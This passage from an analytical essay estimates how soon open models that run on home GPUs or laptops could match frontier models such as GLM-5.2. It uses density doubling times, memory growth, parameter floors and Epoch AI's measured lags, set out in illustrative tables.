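Forecasts stated in index points are harder to check, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives Qwen3.6-27B a score of 46 in May 2026, and Qubrid gives it 38 on a later version of the index. The article forecasts a score of about 75 by May 2027 for the best open model on a 128 GB laptop. It bases this on the best score's rise from 10 to 47 in two years, a doubling every 10.7 months. But at that rate the score would be 47 × 2^(12/10.7) = 102, not 75, and 102 is impossible if the index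 has a maximum of 100. A score of 75 would need a doubling time of almost 18 months. A score with a maximum can't keep doubling, so neither number is a useful forecast.

solresol admits to a bad record and says that past predictions were consistently too cautious. The evidence from August points the same way for Osman, but two forecasters are far too few to show that people generally underestimate home models. Those whose forecasts failed also have less reason to write about them.

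### A projection from the doubling time

Osman's more exact figure is 17 months, and it follows from the densing law. Going from 744B to 27B is a factor of 27.6, or 4.8 halvings:

4.8 × 3.5 months = 16.7 months

That puts the date at November 2027, counting from GLM-5.2's release. Osman warns in the written version of the talk that the law does not provide a schedule for coding agents. The result also depends on counting all of GLM-5.2's parameters. Only 40B of them are active for each token, and going from 40B to 27B would take two months at the same rate. Starting from the geometric mean of total and active parameters, about 173B, gives 9.4 months.

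The next table varies three assumptions. It assumes that GLM-5.2 is a typical large model, that the home user runs a 27B model on a 32 GB card, and that a 48 GB card would hold a model 1.5 times as large. All the figures are illustrative and are in months.

| Density doubles every | 32 GB card | 48 GB card | Large models double in size, 32 GB | Large models double, 48 GB | Large models quadruple, 32 GB |
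|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 12 | 10 | 14 | 13 | 17 |
| 3.5 months | 17 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 24 |
| 7 months | 33 | 29 | 40 | 36 | 47 |
| 12 months | 57 | 50 | 69 | 62 | 81 |

The doubling time affects the projected date more than any plausible change in memory or model size. If it is 7 months, a home model reaches GLM-5.2's level in spring 2029 instead of November 2027. If it is 12 months, a home model gets there in early 2031.

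Outside forecasts imply doubling times across this whole range and beyond it. The hardware site CraftRigs expects a 13B model in 2028 to do what 34B to 50B models do today. If that is two years away, the doubling time T is 12 to 17 months. The investor Tunguz claims that the model size needed to match GPT-4o's score on HumanEval fell 450-fold in 23 months, which means it halved every 2.6 months. His example is Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone. If that model counts as 4B, his claim implies that GPT-4o had 1,800B parameters, a number OpenAI has never confirmed. If GPT-4o had 200B, the fall would be 50-fold and the halving time 4.1 months. The comparison also relies on HumanEval, which is nearly saturated.

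A T of 12 months would imply a lag of several years, which is hard to reconcile with the progress of home models so far. For agentic tasks, a T between 3.5 and 7 months seems more reasonable. The price trend that Gundlach and colleagues measured across software engineering, science and mathematics falls mostly within that range, though part of the trend comes from cheaper hardware and competition.

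Extra memory saves more time when density grows slowly. Moving from a 32 GB card to a 48 GB card adds 0.58 of a doubling, which saves two months at T = 3.5 and seven at T = 12. If the cache and software overhead are the same size on both cards, the gain is 0.77 of a doubling, or about three and nine months.

Steady growth in memory has the same effect. If it doubles every M months, the time until a home model reaches a fixed target is

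number of halvings ÷ (1/T + 1/M)

If M is 61 months, its average from 2017 to 2025, the wait to reach GLM-5.2's level falls from 16.7 to 15.8 months at T = 3.5, but from 57 to 48 months at T = 12. The memory shortage makes even this illustration optimistic for the next year or two.

More memory helps only if developers release good models that use it. In August 2026 it offered little benefit, at least on one index. A commenter in anana_'s thread, *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*, notes that the 27B model beat every open model between 40B and 150B.

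Growth in the size of frontier models lengthens home users' wait for later models, but it does not change the date for GLM-5.2, whose size is fixed. If large models double in size every two years and the memory of home cards stays the same, the lag grows by 1.75 months a year at T = 3.5, 3.5 months a year at T = 7 and six months a year at T = 12. The lag would stay constant only if the memory of home cards also doubled every two years.

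### Adding a size floor

These projections let the required size shrink forever. A floor F stops it at some point:

required size after t months = the larger of F and N_F × 2^(−t/T)

If F is smaller than the home model, the date does not change, because the home model arrives before the floor matters. A floor of 3B or 20B has no effect on the table. A floor of 60B removes every date from the 32 GB columns, for any T. Home users would then need a card with at least 42 GB, using Epoch AI's allowances for cache and overhead, and the date would depend on NVIDIA rather than on model developers. The same floor can rule out one device but not another. A floor of 20B would not affect Osman's forecast, but Pateder's would fail if his laptop holds only a 14B model.

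A floor below the home model's size can still cause a delay if it works differently. Suppose that part of the model, such as its stored facts, can't shrink at all, and that only the rest halves every T months. The required size is then

F + (N_F − F) × 2^(−t/T)

and the wait is T × log₂((N_F − F) / (N_C − F)). For 744B and 27B, this gives the following illustration:

| Part that can't shrink | T = 3.5 months | T = 7 months |
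|---|---|---|
| 0B | 17 months | 33 months |
| 10B | 19 months | 38 months |
| 20B | 23 months | 47 months |
| 25B | 30 months | 59 months |
| 27B or more | never | never |

If facts took up 10B of a 27B model's parameters, they would hardly limit its skills, but if they took up 25B, the skills would have to fit into the remaining 2B. This kind of limit seems more realistic than a sudden stop in progress, since factual recall at a given size has improved very little while other scores have risen quickly. An agent that looks up facts could therefore save memory and also shorten the wait for capable models that fit on consumer GPUs.

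Chen guesses, without giving a supporting measurement, that all of humanity's knowledge might compress to an irreducible core of "tens of GB", and takes this as a hopeful sign for consumer GPUs. Only part of that range fits on a consumer card. An RTX 5090 can run a 20 GB model, which has 37B parameters at 4 bits, but 40 GB is too much for it. If the 20 GB is pure information, a model that stores two bits of knowledge per parameter would need 80B parameters to hold it, which take up 43 GB at 4 bits and would not fit either.

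The floor may also be higher for harder capabilities, as it seemed to be on the easier tiers of AgentFloor. Suppose the newest frontier capability needs at least 3B parameters in 2026 and this number doubles every year. It would pass 40B, the most that fits on a 32 GB card, in 2030. Home models would keep matching older frontier models until then, and the lag would look constant until it became infinite. The yearly doubling is invented, because nobody has measured a floor for a frontier task. But the example shows that a constant lag today is no evidence that the floor will stay within what a home card can hold.

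### Why the observed lag is shorter

The formula gives much longer lags than researchers have measured. For a frontier model of 2,000B parameters and a home model of 27B, it gives 22 months, while Epoch AI measured 6 to 12 months in 2025.

Epoch AI's newer ECI data show a slightly longer lag, but still less than 22 months. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 145.0 in April 2026, about 12.5 months after the trend line for frontier models passed that level. Given the uncertainty in the small model's score, the lag could be anywhere from 10 to 15 months. Gemma 4 31B, from the same month, was 14 months behind the trend line.

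Frontier models may be smaller than 2,000B. At T = 3.5, the formula gives lags of 6 to 12 months only if frontier models have roughly 90B to 290B parameters. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, the one frontier model with a listed size, at 1,800B, for which the formula predicts that a 27B model needs 21 months to catch up. But Google's Gemma 2 27B overtook GPT-4's June 2023 version in users' votes after 12 months, and Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, with only 14B parameters, overtook it on graduate-level science questions after 10.

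The formula therefore fails here even when the model's size is known, though not on every measure. On the ECI, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores higher than the June version, and the first home-size model in the table to pass the original is Phi-4, which came out 21 months after it. Both GPT-4 scores have wide error ranges. Unknown sizes probably explain some of the gap, but not all of it.

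A better explanation is that the largest models have a lower density. We can test this by comparing models of different sizes that one developer released at about the same time, because neither the date nor the developer's methods can then explain the difference. The next table converts gaps in ECI score into months using the progress of Google's 27B to 31B Gemma models, which gained 20 points between June 2024 and April 2026, or 0.94 points a month. The calculation is illustrative and based on Epoch AI's scores.

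| Models | Doublings in size | Lag by the formula | ECI gap | Lag at Gemma's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 3.1 | 11 months | 10.1 | 11 months |
| Llama 3.1 70B and 405B | 2.5 | 9 months | 3.5 | 4 months |
| gpt-oss 20b and 120b | 2.5 | 9 months | 3.9 | 4 months |
| Qwen3.5 35B and 397B | 3.5 | 12 months | 3.2 | 3 months |

The formula predicts the lag correctly for the two smaller Llama models, but for the other pairs it predicts a lag two to four times too long. If it overestimates the lag for frontier models by the same factor, the projected lag falls from 22 months to between 6 and 10, which is about what Epoch AI measured in 2025. Sparse designs can't explain the Llama result, because all three models are dense. Each ECI score is uncertain by several points, so the exact factors are unreliable.

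A shorter doubling time, T, could also produce the observed lag, since the lag is T multiplied by the number of doublings. If T were two months, a 2,000B model would be 12 months ahead. But the two smaller Llama models would then be only six months apart, while their scores suggest a gap of eleven months. Lower density at large sizes is consistent with both the observed lag and the eleven-month gap.

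Developers may also tune small models to benchmarks, making them look better than they are. Tuning and low density would both narrow the gaps in the table, so they are hard to tell apart. The size of a gap can also depend heavily on the test. At its release in March 2025, Gemma 3 27B was less than five months behind the frontier in users' votes but more than a year behind on graduate-level science questions, according to Epoch AI's scores. Google may have put more effort into making answers pleasant than into science.

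Adding the four months suggested by the private tests of open models raises the observed lag to at most 16 months, still well short of 22. Tuning alone therefore does not explain the whole difference, and the lower density of very large models probably accounts for more of it.

Extending the observed lag gives earlier dates than most published forecasts. Frontier models reached GLM-5.2's ECI score in autumn 2025, so at a lag of 12.5 months a home model would match GLM-5.2 in the last quarter of 2026, a year before Osman's date. A home model would match Fable 5 in mid-2027, or in autumn 2027 with four months added for tuning. Jin's forecast is close to the second date, and solresol's is at least a few months later. These dates are also illustrations, and they assume that the lag stays constant, no floor applies, and a model with the same ECI score does equally well on agentic tasks. The last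 assumption is the weakest, because models with similar scores on short tests can differ twofold in errors per step.
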